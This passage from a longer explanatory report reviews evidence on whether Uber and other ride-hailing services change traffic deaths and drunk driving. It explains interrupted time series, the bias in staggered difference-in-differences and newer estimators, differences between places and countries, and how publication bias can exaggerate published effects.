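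Most ride-hailing estimates are small enough that the method could easily leave their sign in doubt. In Dills and Mulholland's data, fatal crash rates fell by about 9% over three years before Uber arrived, so they must have shifted by about 3% in at least one year. With M̄ = 1, that shift alone puts a margin of 3 points on either side of any first-year estimate. Their main estimate was a fall of 1%, which is smaller than that margin.

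### When the service stops and starts again

The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics criticises Anderson and Davis for having no outside source of variation in trips, meaning something that changes the number of rides but does not otherwise affect drunk driving. Suspensions come closer to providing one. When a ban or a dispute with regulators shuts Uber down for a few months, slow-moving confounders such as smartphone ownership and the economy have little time to change and affect the comparison.

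Christopher Morrison and colleagues used this idea in *Ridesharing and Motor Vehicle Crashes in 4 US Cities* (2018). They chose Las Vegas, Reno, Portland and San Antonio because Uber launched, stopped and resumed in all four between 2013 and 2016. They expected a resumption to change ridership more abruptly than a launch, presumably because many people already had the app. Their data were weekly counts of crashes with injuries and the share that involved alcohol. Popular Science's *Uber can actually help prevent drunk driving accidents* and The Journalist's Resource give further results for each city:

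| City | Length of pause | Alcohol-involved crashes after Uber returned | All injury crashes after Uber returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 4 months | −62%, or 3.1 fewer a week | No change |
| San Antonio | 6 months | About −40%, or 3 fewer a week | Inconclusive |
| Reno | 10 months | No fall | No change |
| Las Vegas | At least 3 months | Incomplete data | No change |

The method, interrupted time series, uses each city's own past as the counterfactual. In its simplest form, the model is:

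Y_t = a + b·t + c·After_t + ε_t

Y_t is the number of crashes in week t, and After_t is 1 once Uber has returned. The line a + b·t, extended past that date, estimates what would have happened without Uber, and c measures how far crashes depart from that line. This assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting crashes changed at about the same time. Without a comparison city, the estimate can't separate Uber's effect from that of a wet spring or a statewide police campaign. Seasons are a particular problem when the pause lasts only a few months, because the weeks with and without Uber fall at different times of year.

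Uber's return probably doesn't explain all of Portland's fall in alcohol-involved crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% fall to an 86% fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But even a 39% fall would require Uber to have replaced a large share of the city's most dangerous drunk driving almost at once. According to Penn Medicine's *Impacts of ride-hailing on crashes differ from city to city*, the Portland data end on 6 October 2015, only months after the service resumed. Police may have recorded alcohol less often, which would reduce the alcohol-involved count and leave the total unchanged, as happened in Portland. The total could also have stayed the same because three fewer crashes a week were too few to show up in it, or because other crashes increased.

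If Uber reduces crashes, its first launch should reduce them too. In San Antonio, the launch coincided with 1.9 fewer serious-injury crashes a week, but Portland had no significant change. The study covered only Uber. Where Lyft or another service kept running, Uber's pause did not stop ride-hailing entirely.

Ride-hailing was also suspended in Austin, but the effect there is harder to interpret. Uber and Lyft began operating in the city in June 2014 and left on 9 May 2016 over a rule that required fingerprint checks on drivers. *Associating ridesourcing with road safety outcomes* reports that crash and injury rates in the surrounding county were falling when the companies arrived and rising before they left. Projecting the earlier decline past June 2014 would make their arrival look harmful, and projecting the later rise past May 2016 would make their departure look beneficial even if crash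 rates had only levelled off. A change in the county's crash trend unrelated to ride-hailing could produce both results.

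## When cities launch at different times

Ride-hailing launches in US cities were staggered over several years. The standard regression, two-way fixed effects, combines all the launch dates into one estimate. It uses cities that already have the service as a comparison group for cities that get it later. If the effect of the service changes after launch, the estimate can therefore have the wrong sign, even when parallel trends holds.

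### How a benefit can look like a harm

Suppose two cities would each have 10 deaths per million residents in every period without ride-hailing. The early city gets the service in period 2, and it prevents one death per million in that period and five in period 3, when more people use it. The late city gets the service in period 3, and it prevents one death per million in that period.

| Deaths per million | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
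|---|---|---|---|
| Early city | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Late city | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The regression makes two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, deaths fall by 1 in the early city and stay the same in the late city, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, only the late city launches, so the early city serves as the comparison. Deaths fall by 1 in the late city and by 4 in the early city:

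−1 − (−4) = +3

The fall of 4 is the early city's growing benefit from ride-hailing, but the regression uses it to estimate how deaths in the late city would have changed without ride-hailing. Averaging the two comparisons gives +1. A researcher would conclude that ride-hailing adds one death per million, although it prevented deaths everywhere it operated, by an average of 2.3 per million.

The error arises because the early city's benefit grew. If it had stayed at one death prevented per million, both comparisons would have given −1. A growing harm would cause the opposite error and could make a dangerous service look safe.

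The effects of ride-hailing are likely to grow over time, because its number of users and its service area both grow. In *Ride-Sharing the Wealth*, Koling, Armanios and colleagues compared old and new maps of Uber's service areas. In Washington, Uber first covered the city, parts of two neighbouring counties and two airports. Its service area now extends nearly 100 miles in several directions.

### Goodman-Bacon's decomposition

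In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that a two-way fixed effects estimate is always a weighted average of simple comparisons like these:

β = Σ s_k·β_k

Each β_k is a difference-in-differences estimate that compares places that launch with places whose status does not change over the same periods. The weights s_k are positive and add up to 1. *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for researchers by Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), explains that larger groups get more weight, as do groups that launch near the middle of the period the data cover.

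Adding a third city that never gets the service, and has 10 deaths per million throughout, shows how much the mix of comparisons matters:

| Comparison | Estimate | Weight with two cities | Weight with three cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early city with late city, before the late launch | −1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Late city with early city, after the early launch | +3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Early city with never-served city | −3 | – | 1/3 |
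| Late city with never-served city | −1 | – | 1/3 |
| Regression estimate | | +1 | −1 |

Including one city that never gets the service is enough to correct the estimate's sign. With many such cities, the estimate approaches −2 rather than the true average of −2.3, because the regression does not weight every period of service equally.

The two-city estimate can also be written in terms of the true effects:

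β = 1 × (−1) − ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−1) = +1

The early city's effect in period 3 has a negative weight, so the more deaths the service prevents there, the more harmful it looks. Economists call this the negative-weights problem. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed that an ordinary event study can also have this problem, and that its estimates are biased if the effect develops differently in places that launched at different times.

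### Which ride-hailing studies are most vulnerable

Koling and colleagues ran Goodman-Bacon's decomposition on 167 US metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2019, all of which had Uber or Lyft by the end. Many of the comparisons were of later launches with earlier ones, and the estimates from these and the other comparisons varied in size and sign. They concluded that two-way fixed effects was unsuitable and used newer methods. But they studied jobs, wages and economic output, so their results cannot show how large the bias is for road deaths.

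Among the studies of road deaths, those with many never-served places are the least vulnerable to the negative-weights problem. Barrios and colleagues had 1,771 such places out of 2,970, so already-served cities probably had little influence on their results. Greenwood and Wattal's estimate is also less vulnerable, because only a small share of California towns had UberX. The problem is therefore unlikely to explain why these two studies disagree.

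Brazil and Kirk's follow-up study is much more vulnerable to bias from staggered launches, because in the last three years of its data at most about a dozen of its 100 metropolitan areas still lacked Uber. If Uber prevented more deaths as its use grew, comparisons with already-served areas would hide some of the benefit, and the county trends in the regression could hide more. Their finding of no association is therefore weak evidence against a benefit that took several years to develop.

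Anderson and Davis's launch-date estimates have a similar weakness, especially those for the first 10 or 25 areas that Uber entered, because Uber was serving every area in those samples sooner. Their trip-count measure is less affected because it rises with use. If every ride prevents the same number of deaths, growth in ridership does not bias the estimate, but it can if later rides prevent more or fewer deaths than earlier ones.

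### Comparing only with places that do not have the service

The newer methods avoid the problem by never using an already-served place as a comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start by grouping places according to when they launched. They then estimate a separate effect for each group g in each period t:

ATT(g,t) = (Ȳ_g,t − Ȳ_g,g−1) − (Ȳ_c,t − Ȳ_c,g−1)

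ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, and Ȳ is the average outcome. The first bracket is the change in group g since the period just before its launch. The second is the change over the same time in a comparison group c, which contains either places that never get the service or all places that do not have it yet. In the three-city example, the early city's estimated effect in period 3 is (5 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −5. The other two estimates are both −1, and all three match the true effects.

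The last step is to average these estimates, and the result depends on how they are weighted. Giving equal weight to each period of service in each city yields −2.3. Averaging first by time since launch gives −1 for the first period of service and −5 for the second, or −3 overall. The −5 comes from the early city alone, so this method gives extra weight to cities that launched early.

Sun and Abraham's method estimates the same kind of effects in a single regression, with a separate variable for every combination of launch group and time since launch. It compares places that get the service with places that never do. Without other controls, it gives the same estimates as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with that comparison group.

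Imputation, which Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess developed, works differently:

1. Fit a constant for each city and each period, using only the observations without the service.
2. Add the two constants to predict how many deaths each served city would have had without it.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual number of deaths, and average the differences.

This uses every place that does not yet have the service, and all the periods before launch rather than just the last one. The extra periods can help a lot with rare events such as road deaths. If chance affects each month independently, measuring the change from a single month gives a standard error about 36% larger than measuring it from the average of 12 earlier months. The advantage shrinks when high or low counts tend to persist from month to month.

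| Method | Comparison group | When trends must be parallel | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | All places, including those already served | Before and after launch, with effects that do not change over time | Usually the highest |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, not-yet-served version | Places without the service at that date | After launch | Lower |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, never-served version, or Sun and Abraham | Places that never get the service | After launch | Can be very low if there are few such places |
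| Imputation | Places without the service at that date, using all earlier periods | Before and after launch | Usually between the first two |

Imputation is precise, but it also relies on parallel trends in the years before launch. If the launch cities were already diverging from the others, for example during a recession, its estimates can be biased even if the trends were parallel after launch.

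Baker and colleagues advise against two-way fixed effects for staggered launches. It may give nearly the same answer as newer methods when there are many unserved places or the effect barely changes, but researchers can only find out by running a newer method too. They also want researchers to state which version of parallel trends they are assuming. Never-served places may be too different for a good comparison, while places about to launch may have chosen their date because of recent changes in the outcome. In their example, the expansion of Medicaid, they prefer to use all places that have not yet expanded as the comparison group.

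That choice also suits ride-hailing, because a large city that will get Uber next year is probably a better comparison than a rural county that never will. But none of these methods removes ordinary confounding.

### How often the choice of method matters

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers with staggered launches. The two-way fixed effects estimate had the opposite sign in 14.9% of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and in 12.0% of comparisons with imputation. Many of these reversals were noise around small effects. Hull estimates that two-way fixed effects produces a statistically significant result with the wrong sign in only 0.7% to 2.4% of cases.

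The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger for the first method and 9% larger for imputation. A 40% increase would widen the interval for Anderson and Davis's launch-date estimate of alcohol-related crashes in all areas from −7% to +2% out to −9% to +4%. Offsetting that increase would take about twice as much data.

In business research, the choice of method matters more. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied Hull's approach to 355 regressions from 40 papers. The sign changed in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons, and standard errors were 61% and 30% larger. With imputation, the clearest predictor of a sign change was a lack of never-served units, which is the situation in many company rollouts.

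These rates do not apply directly to the ride-hailing dispute. Both analyses exclude regressions with separate trends for each place or with controls that change over time, and most of the ride-hailing studies use at least one of these. When Proserpio re-ran the analyses in 12 papers with such controls, keeping the controls in the imputation, the sign of the estimate changed in only 3 of 100 comparisons.

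### UberX in São Paulo

*Ride-Sharing and Public Safety* (Zago, 2026) uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to study UberX in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The data cover all 645 municipalities quarterly from 2012 to 2021. UberX entered the state capital in 2014 and had reached 238 municipalities by 2021. Zago compared municipalities that had UberX with those without it at each date, controlling for population density and income per person.

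The results depend heavily on how Zago averages the effects. The simple average gives equal weight to each quarter of service in each city, while the event-study average gives equal weight to each length of time since launch:

| Outcome | Simple average | Event-study average | Event-study average without the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic injuries | −5% | −28% | −28% |
| Traffic manslaughter | −3% | −15% | −15% |
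| Traffic homicide | +1% | +16% | −1% |
| Drunk-driving tickets | −4% | −2% | −9% |

None of the simple averages is statistically significant, but the event-study averages are significant for injuries, manslaughter and homicide. In Brazilian law, traffic manslaughter is a death that a driver causes through negligence or recklessness. Traffic homicide is a death caused by a driver who disregards the likelihood of killing someone, for instance by driving aggressively while drunk. As in several US studies, Zago added one to each count before taking logs, so the percentages are only approximate for towns with few cases.

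Zago emphasises the event-study averages, arguing that Uber's effects take time to appear. The most consistent effects emerge 12 to 15 quarters after launch. Cities that launched in 2019 showed almost no effect on traffic outcomes, but they had at most 11 further quarters of data, so none of them contributes to those estimates. The apparent delayed benefit may therefore partly reflect a change in which cities Zago could observe. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for this by following the same set of cities over the whole period.

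The pandemic is another possible explanation. For cities that got UberX between mid-2016 and early 2017, the period 12 to 15 quarters later runs from the second half of 2019 to the end of 2020. If lockdowns reduced traffic more in those cities than in the smaller towns without Uber, the estimated effect of Uber would include that difference.

Zago estimated that injuries fell by 28% across the whole state, but by only about 15% when cities of at least 100,000 people were compared with each other, and by 12.5% among smaller cities. Much of the statewide estimate may therefore come from comparing big cities with small towns, although the mix of launch dates also differs between the samples.

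The increase in traffic homicide comes entirely from the capital, where it more than tripled. Because the capital is the only city in its launch group, the method cannot distinguish Uber's effect from anything else that changed there. Estimates for Campos do Jordão, another single-city group, which got UberX in 2018, show how unreliable such results can be. Traffic injuries there more than doubled and manslaughter fell by 47%. Both estimates have tiny standard errors, which cannot reflect the town's ordinary variation.

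Some of the comparison cities also had access to Uber. Zago took launch dates from Uber's blog, which did not list Osasco and other suburbs of the capital where people could order rides. If UberX reduced injuries there too, the estimates would understate its benefit.

The simple average is the safer summary because it does not give extra weight to the few cities that launched early. For injuries, its 95% confidence interval runs from an 11% fall to a 1% rise, which is compatible with a useful reduction but does not establish one. Neither average shows a clear change in the tickets, the only outcome that directly concerns drunk driving.

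### When no unserved city remains

In the two-city example, no newer method can estimate any effect in period 3, because both cities have the service by then and nothing in the data shows what would have happened without it. Baker and colleagues recommend using the last group to launch as the comparison and dropping the data from its launch date onward. This leaves only the early city's first effect, −1. Its later, larger benefit of −5 cannot be recovered. Two-way fixed effects will still produce an estimate for the full period, but only by using cities that already have the service as comparisons.

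UberX or Lyft entered nearly all large North American cities in under two years, which left little time to compare cities that had ride-hailing with cities that didn't. Uber provided most of its rides after that period. A comparison between large cities can therefore show the effect of the first year or two, when few people used the service, but not the effect of widespread use. The study by Koling and colleagues has the same limit, since all the areas it covers eventually had Uber or Lyft.

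Researchers who want to estimate long-run effects must make stronger assumptions. They can compare cities with rural places that never got the service, if they assume deaths in both would have followed the same trend without it. They can compare places with heavy and light use, as Anderson and Davis did, if they assume both respond to rides in the same way. Suspensions of service can create a new comparison, but most last only a few months.

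Adoption can be staggered even when a company releases a product everywhere at once, because customers start using it at different times. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses these differences in timing to study software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, grouping them by adoption date. But customers choose when to adopt, which can bias the results. If a project takes up an AI tool just as it hires more programmers, some of the new programmers' work will look like an effect of the tool when the project is compared with others that have not adopted it yet.

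## Effects that differ by place and harms that offset each other

If ride-hailing reduces deaths in some places and increases them in others, an average effect can hide both. In a 2022 review, Morrison and colleagues, including Brazil and Kirk, asked why researchers using similar methods, sometimes in the same cities, had reached such different answers. They explained the disagreement partly by noting that ride-hailing affects crashes in several ways at once, and that the balance of these effects varies from place to place.

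### Several causes at once

Uber advertises that it reduces drunk driving. But the estimated effects are small, so it takes a very large number of rides to reduce drunk driving noticeably across a whole population.

Ride-hailing also adds traffic, and accounts for up to 13% of all miles driven in some cities. More vehicles have more chances to collide, but heavy traffic moves more slowly, which lowers the number of crashes per vehicle. Doubling the number of rides therefore may not double the harm.

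The drivers and cars are different too. Ride-hailing drivers are younger than the general population, and the leading companies require little driving experience. They may also be tired from long shifts or distracted by glancing away from the road. Uber's age limit for cars probably makes its fleet newer than average, but those cars cover more miles and wear out sooner. Researchers have barely tested any of this.

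Pedestrians may face more risk because drivers pick up and drop off passengers at the edge of the road. The review found only two studies that separated pedestrians from other road users, and both reported more pedestrian crashes. The one in New York City found no increase in crashes involving cyclists.

The effect of ride-hailing depends on a city's public transport. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the train adds a car trip, and in a city with good trains, fewer drinkers would have driven without ride-hailing. Such a city could get most of the extra traffic and little of the reduction in drunk driving, while a city with many bars and no night bus could get the reverse.

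### Dense counties and sparse ones

Brazil and Kirk looked for this kind of variation in their follow-up study, which found no association between Uber and deaths on average. They ranked counties by each of 14 local characteristics, such as population density, bus frequency, income and binge drinking, and estimated the association separately for the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter.

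Only two characteristics made a clear difference: population density, and the share of residents who live in an urban area as the census defines it. The estimated changes, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Counties | All deaths | Weekend and holiday deaths | Alcohol-involved deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest quarter | +6% (+1% to +12%) | +16% (+1% to +30%) | +9% (+1% to +18%) |
| Least dense quarter | +1% (−5% to +7%) | +2% (−7% to +11%) | −7% (−15% to +1%) |
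| Most urban quarter | +10% (+3% to +16%) | +19% (+5% to +33%) | +10% (−1% to +22%) |
| Least urban quarter | −2% (−10% to +6%) | +2% (−11% to +14%) | −11% (−22% to 0%) |

Brazil and Kirk had suggested that ride-hailing might reduce drunk driving more in dense centres than in the suburbs, but the result was the opposite. They think congestion may be the cause. According to Uber's own safety report, crashes involving its drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the national average, so they suggest that the extra deaths may mostly involve other drivers. That comparison probably overstates Uber's safety, because its drivers work mainly in cities, where traffic is slower and crashes are less deadly.

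Testing enough subgroups will produce some significant results by chance. For total population, density and urban share, Brazil and Kirk report 27 estimates, of which five are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two. But the five are not independent, because dense counties are mostly urban and weekend deaths are also counted in all deaths. None of the five would pass a strict correction for 27 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.002, since the smallest is 0.004.

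Comparing the groups directly is a better test. For alcohol-involved deaths, the densest and least dense counties differ by 16 points, with a standard error of about 6. For a single characteristic, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 140 tries. A search across 14 independent characteristics would turn up at least one such gap by chance about 10% of the time.

So the result is suggestive. Barrios and colleagues provide some support, since they also found their increase in large cities, although they used the same federal crash records. Readers can make this correction only because Brazil and Kirk reported all 14 characteristics. They couldn't make it if a company published only the 11% fall in the least urban counties.

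### Evidence from other countries

Results from other countries look more favourable than the American ones. Morrison and colleagues cite research linking ride-hailing to fewer crash deaths in Brazil, Chile and South Africa, though they describe the South African association as small. They list no association for the United Kingdom. After Uber's arrival, slight injuries rose in London and fell elsewhere in Great Britain.

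The effects of ride-hailing are likely to differ by country. Flor, Ortuño and Guirao (2022), in *Does the Implementation of Ride-Hailing Services Affect Urban Road Safety?*, note that 112.5 people per million residents died on US roads in 2018, compared with 38.6 in Spain and 27.6 in the United Kingdom. Where roads are already as safe as in Spain or the United Kingdom, ride-hailing may prevent fewer deaths, and extra traffic could matter more.

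The review counts three Chilean studies as finding fewer deaths, but two of them did not. One of the two, *Differential impacts of ridesharing on alcohol-related crashes by socioeconomic municipalities* (Blazquez, Cedeño Laurent and Nazif-Munoz, 2021), compared alcohol-related crashes in Santiago between January and mid-September 2014, just after Uber launched, with those in the same months of 2013. Crashes fell by 29% in the richest municipalities and did not change significantly in the poorest. Fatal crashes did not change detectably in either.

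The difference between municipalities makes sense because Uber accepted only credit cards in Chile at first, and rich Chileans were far more likely to have one. But the study has no comparison city, and some of the falls are too large to believe. Crashes fell by 61% in the second-richest group of municipalities and by 82% in Las Condes, a wealthy district. A change in how the police recorded alcohol is a more likely explanation than a few months of Uber service.

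*State or market?* (Nazif-Muñoz, Batomen and colleagues, 2020) compares Uber with two drink-driving laws, using weekly deaths and injuries in alcohol-related crashes from 2010 to 2017. In Santiago, it estimates a 29% fall after a 2012 law that lowered the alcohol limit, and a 41% fall after a 2014 law that set a minimum of one year in prison for drunk drivers who kill or seriously injure someone. For Uber it estimates a 28% fall, which is not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the laws coincided with decreases and Uber did not, but the estimates for Uber and the first law are almost identical. Uber launched only eight months before the second law, so the data can barely separate their effects.

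Lagos, Muñoz-Acevedo and Zulehner (2025), in *Transport Policy in the Digital Age*, used difference-in-differences and found that ride-hailing significantly reduced drunk-driving deaths in Chile, especially among female passengers and among male drivers at night.

*Assessment of the impact of Uber system implementation on mortality* (de Aquino, Silva and de Morais Neto, 2024) analysed each of Brazil's 27 capital cities separately. It found no effect on traffic deaths in 25 of them after a year, and reductions in Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte. Those two reductions could be due to chance. If Uber had no effect anywhere, 27 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce two or more significant reductions about 15% of the time.

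Flor and colleagues studied Madrid's 21 districts from 2013 to 2019. They associate the arrival of Uber and Cabify, a Spanish competitor, with about 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries, but also with about 5% more minor injuries and 3% more victims overall. They date the services' arrival citywide, not by district, so the study is essentially a before-and-after comparison. Anything else that made Madrid's crashes less severe could have produced this pattern.

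The type of vehicle may matter as much as the country. In the Dominican Republic, where Uber offers rides on motorcycles, fatal motorcycle crashes rose in the cities that got the service, according to *Ridesharing a new traffic risk?*.

### More rides and more drinking

A reliable ride home makes a night out cheaper, so people may go out more often and drink more when they do. As bars fill up, going out also becomes more attractive to people who drive home. To test whether drinking rose, Teltser, Lennon and Burgdorf (2021), in *Do ridesharing services increase alcohol consumption?*, used a federal health survey that asks people how much they drank in the past 30 days. Their data cover about 1.4 million adults aged 21 to 64 in 225 urban areas from 2009 to 2017. With two-way fixed effects and controls for personal and local characteristics, they estimate these changes after UberX arrived:

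| Measure | Ages 21–64 | Ages 21–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which people drank | +2.7% (+0.3% to +5.1%) | +4.4% |
| Drinks per drinking day | +3.6% (+0.5% to +6.7%) | +5.5% |
| Total drinks | +5.4% (+0.3% to +10.5%) | +7.4% |
| Most drinks on one occasion | +4.3% (+1.6% to +7.0%) | +4.7% |
| Binge-drinking occasions | +5.1% (−2.2% to +12.4%) | +9.5% |

The average person had about 13 drinks a month, so a rise of 5.4% is less than one extra drink a month, but it is a large change across a population. Teltser and colleagues calculate that alcohol prices would have to fall by 18% to have the same effect.

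Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Employment in bars rose by 3.5%, compared with 1.2% in full-service restaurants, so a general increase in spending on leisure is an unlikely explanation. People over 65, few of whom had smartphones, did not drink more. Drinking rose most where public transport was weak.

The main weakness is that UberX launched at different times and eventually reached every area in the main sample, so the regression compares areas getting UberX with areas that already had it. Adding areas with no known launch barely changed the results, but most of those areas have no survey data after 2012, so they can't correct the problem. If drinking kept rising as more people used the service, the estimates are probably too low.

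The subgroup results need the same caution as Brazil and Kirk's. Total drinks rose by 7.7% among men, which is statistically significant, and by 1.2% among women, which is not. The difference of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 4.5, so it would be wrong to conclude that UberX affects only men's drinking.

If UberX leads people to drink more, the extra drinking could cancel out any reduction in drunk driving. Suppose UberX replaces 2% of drunk drives, but people go out drinking 2.7% more often and otherwise travel home as before. Drunk driving then changes by a factor of 0.98 × 1.027 = 1.006, a rise of 0.6%. Studies of crash deaths already include this effect because they count every death, including those that result from the extra drinking.

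Counts of drunk-driving deaths do not include the harm that alcohol does away from the road. Teltser and colleagues cite research that links drinking to assault, self-injury and alcohol poisoning, and that finds a 9% jump in the death rate at age 21, when Americans can legally buy alcohol. Their own study found little change in self-reported health, apart from some signs of more depression. A later study by Lennon and Teltser found that deaths from external causes increased after UberX arrived, although the spread of fentanyl could explain the increase. A company could correctly claim that its app reduces drunk-driving deaths even if total deaths from alcohol rise.

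### Fewer drunk-driving deaths and more deaths

Harms can offset each other on the road too. Suppose 1,000 people would die on a country's roads in a year without ride-hailing, 300 of them in alcohol-related crashes. Ride-hailing cuts alcohol-related deaths by 6% and raises other deaths by 3%:

| | Without ride-hailing | With ride-hailing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related deaths | 300 | 282 | −6% |
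| Other deaths | 700 | 721 | +3% |
| All deaths | 1,000 | 1,003 | +0.3% |

One researcher could report fewer drunk-driving deaths and another could report more traffic deaths, and both would be right. The change in the total is the average of the two changes, weighted by their shares of deaths:

0.3 × (−6%) + 0.7 × (+3%) = +0.3%

Any rise in other deaths above about 2.6% would outweigh the benefit. In practice, the second researcher would probably find no effect. Brazil and Kirk's confidence interval for all deaths is nine percentage points wide, so they could not have detected a rise of 0.3%.

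This looks like a natural way to reconcile the American studies, but most of the researchers estimated both alcohol-related deaths and all deaths. If alcohol accounts for 30% of deaths, the formula also gives the change in other deaths that their results imply:

| Study | Alcohol-related | All | Implied change in other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Davis | −6.1% | −4.0% | −3.1% |
| Barrios and colleagues, no city trends | +0.5% | +1.9% | +2.5% |
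| Barrios and colleagues, straight-line trends | +1.5% | +3.6% | +4.5% |
| Brazil and Kirk, all counties | 0% | +1% | +1.4% |
| Brazil and Kirk, densest counties | +9% | +6% | +4.7% |

None of these studies found that alcohol-related deaths fell while other deaths rose. Anderson and Davis found that both fell, and Barrios and colleagues found that both rose, so offsetting harms can't explain their disagreement.

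Poor alcohol records don't explain the conflict either, because the two studies' results also differ for total deaths, which are counted regardless of who had been drinking.

Differences between places don't explain much of the disagreement either. Barrios and colleagues found an increase in traffic deaths in the largest cities, while Anderson and Davis estimate that most of the lives saved were in the neighbourhoods with the heaviest Uber use, which are also mainly in large cities. Both datasets end in 2016, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong about large American cities in those years, because of chance or bias.

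Morrison and colleagues conclude that ride-hailing probably reduces alcohol-involved crashes, but that increases in other crashes could wholly offset the reduction. The evidence for these increases is more limited, coming largely from Barrios and colleagues and from small-area data from New York. Madrid is the closest to an actual case of offsetting, with fewer severe injuries but more minor ones.

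### From the first cities to the rest

Companies usually have evidence from the first places they enter and want to make claims about everywhere else. Suppose a service cuts deaths by 5% in each of the first 20 cities it enters and raises them by 1% in each of the next 80, all of the same size. A study of the first 20 would correctly report a 5% fall. The average over all 100 is:

0.2 × (−5%) + 0.8 × (+1%) = −0.2%

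Almost none of the early benefit would remain, even though the first study made no mistake.

US cities that got UberX early differed from those that got it later. In the data that Teltser and colleagues used, areas that got UberX by the end of 2014 had an average of 1.8 million residents, compared with 381,000 in areas that got it later. Household incomes were about $7,000 higher in the early areas, and their average score on an index of public transport was 2.9, compared with 1.1. These differences could make the effect on deaths larger or smaller in the later areas. Weaker public transport leaves more drunk driving for Uber to replace, but a small city may have too few Uber drivers to offer a quick ride home when bars close.

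The choice of cities can also mislead by accident. Morrison and colleagues give the example of the four cities where Uber stopped and restarted. Alcohol-involved crashes fell in only two of them. Researchers who happened to study only cities like those two would have reported a general benefit.

One remedy is to estimate the effect separately for each type of city, then weight the results to match the cities the service has not yet entered. If the service cuts deaths by 5% in dense cities and raises them by 1% elsewhere, and only a tenth of the remaining cities are dense, the forecast is a 0.4% rise in deaths. This works only if researchers know which characteristics of a city change the effect. Brazil and Kirk tested 14 characteristics and found two that seemed to matter, but density worked in the opposite direction from what they had expected.

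## Publication bias, analysts' choices and company influence

Publication bias occurs when some results are more likely to reach readers than others. The average of the available studies can then be far from the truth, even when every researcher is competent and honest. A journal can cause this bias by rejecting dull findings, and a company can cause it by withholding its data.

### The arithmetic of selective publication

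Suppose ride-hailing cuts traffic deaths by 2%, and 100 teams each estimate the effect with a standard error of 2 percentage points. For statistical significance, a team needs an estimated fall of at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.92%. That is 0.96 standard errors beyond the true effect, and chance carries about 17 of the 100 teams that far. If journals publish only those 17, the published estimates average:

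−2 − 2 × (0.252 / 0.169) = −5.0

Here 0.169 is the share of a normal distribution more than 0.96 standard errors below its mean, and 0.252 is the height of the curve at that point. Readers would find 17 studies that all report a significant benefit, with an average estimate two and a half times the true effect.

If ride-hailing had no effect, two or three of the 100 teams would find a significant fall by chance, and their estimates would average −4.7%. The published average would therefore be nearly the same whether the service saved lives or did nothing. The number of published studies would differ, but readers rarely know how many teams tried. Milder selection biases the average less. If journals publish every significant fall and a quarter of all other results, the average is −3.0%.

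The exaggeration also depends on how noisy the studies are. With a true effect of −2% and only significant falls in print:

| Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | −2.8% |
| 2 points | 17% | −5.0% |
| 4 points | 7% | −9.6% |

Cairncross and colleagues ran into this problem in their own study of Vancouver, where regulators kept ride-hailing out until 2020. Their synthetic control, which was 84% St Paul and 16% Boston, implied that ride-hailing would have raised traffic deaths by 92% in 2017, a statistically significant increase. They do not believe this estimate. Uber and Lyft accounted for 5.6% of miles driven in the central counties of six large US cities in 2018, so ride-hailing cars would need more than 15 times the crash risk of other traffic to nearly double the deaths. The confidence interval for the average effect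 over all years runs from a 31% fall to a 199% rise, and with errors that large, only an implausible estimate can be statistically significant.

### Detecting the missing studies

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Without selection, the points scatter evenly around the true effect and spread out as the standard error grows, forming a funnel. Selection removes one side of the funnel. In the table above, the published average goes from −2.8% to −9.6% as the studies get noisier, and researchers can test for this kind of slope.

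The test needs a fair number of studies. *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions for pregnant women*, a medical meta-analysis, sets the minimum at ten. A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Some of the noisiest ride-hailing studies cover a single foreign city, where the true effect may be different.

Researchers can also check whether results pile up just past the threshold for significance. Without bias, t-values of 2.0 should be about as common as t-values of 1.9, so a jump between them suggests that journals rejected the near misses or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they passed. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) collected more than 21,000 test results from 25 leading economics journals. In difference-in-differences papers, they found 25% more results just past the 5% significance threshold than just short of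 it, while randomised trials had fewer just past it than just short of it. The difference between the two methods was no longer significant after they adjusted for differences between fields and journals. They also compared the published papers with earlier drafts and found little change, so reviewers' requests for revisions do not seem to cause the pile-up.

Some or even all of the 25% could come from rounding. An effect reported as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a t-value of exactly 2, just past the threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5. Kranz and Pütz devised an adjustment for this, which Brodeur and colleagues (2022) discuss in a reply. With or without the adjustment, the method works only on large collections of results, and a dozen ride-hailing studies might include one or two results near the threshold.

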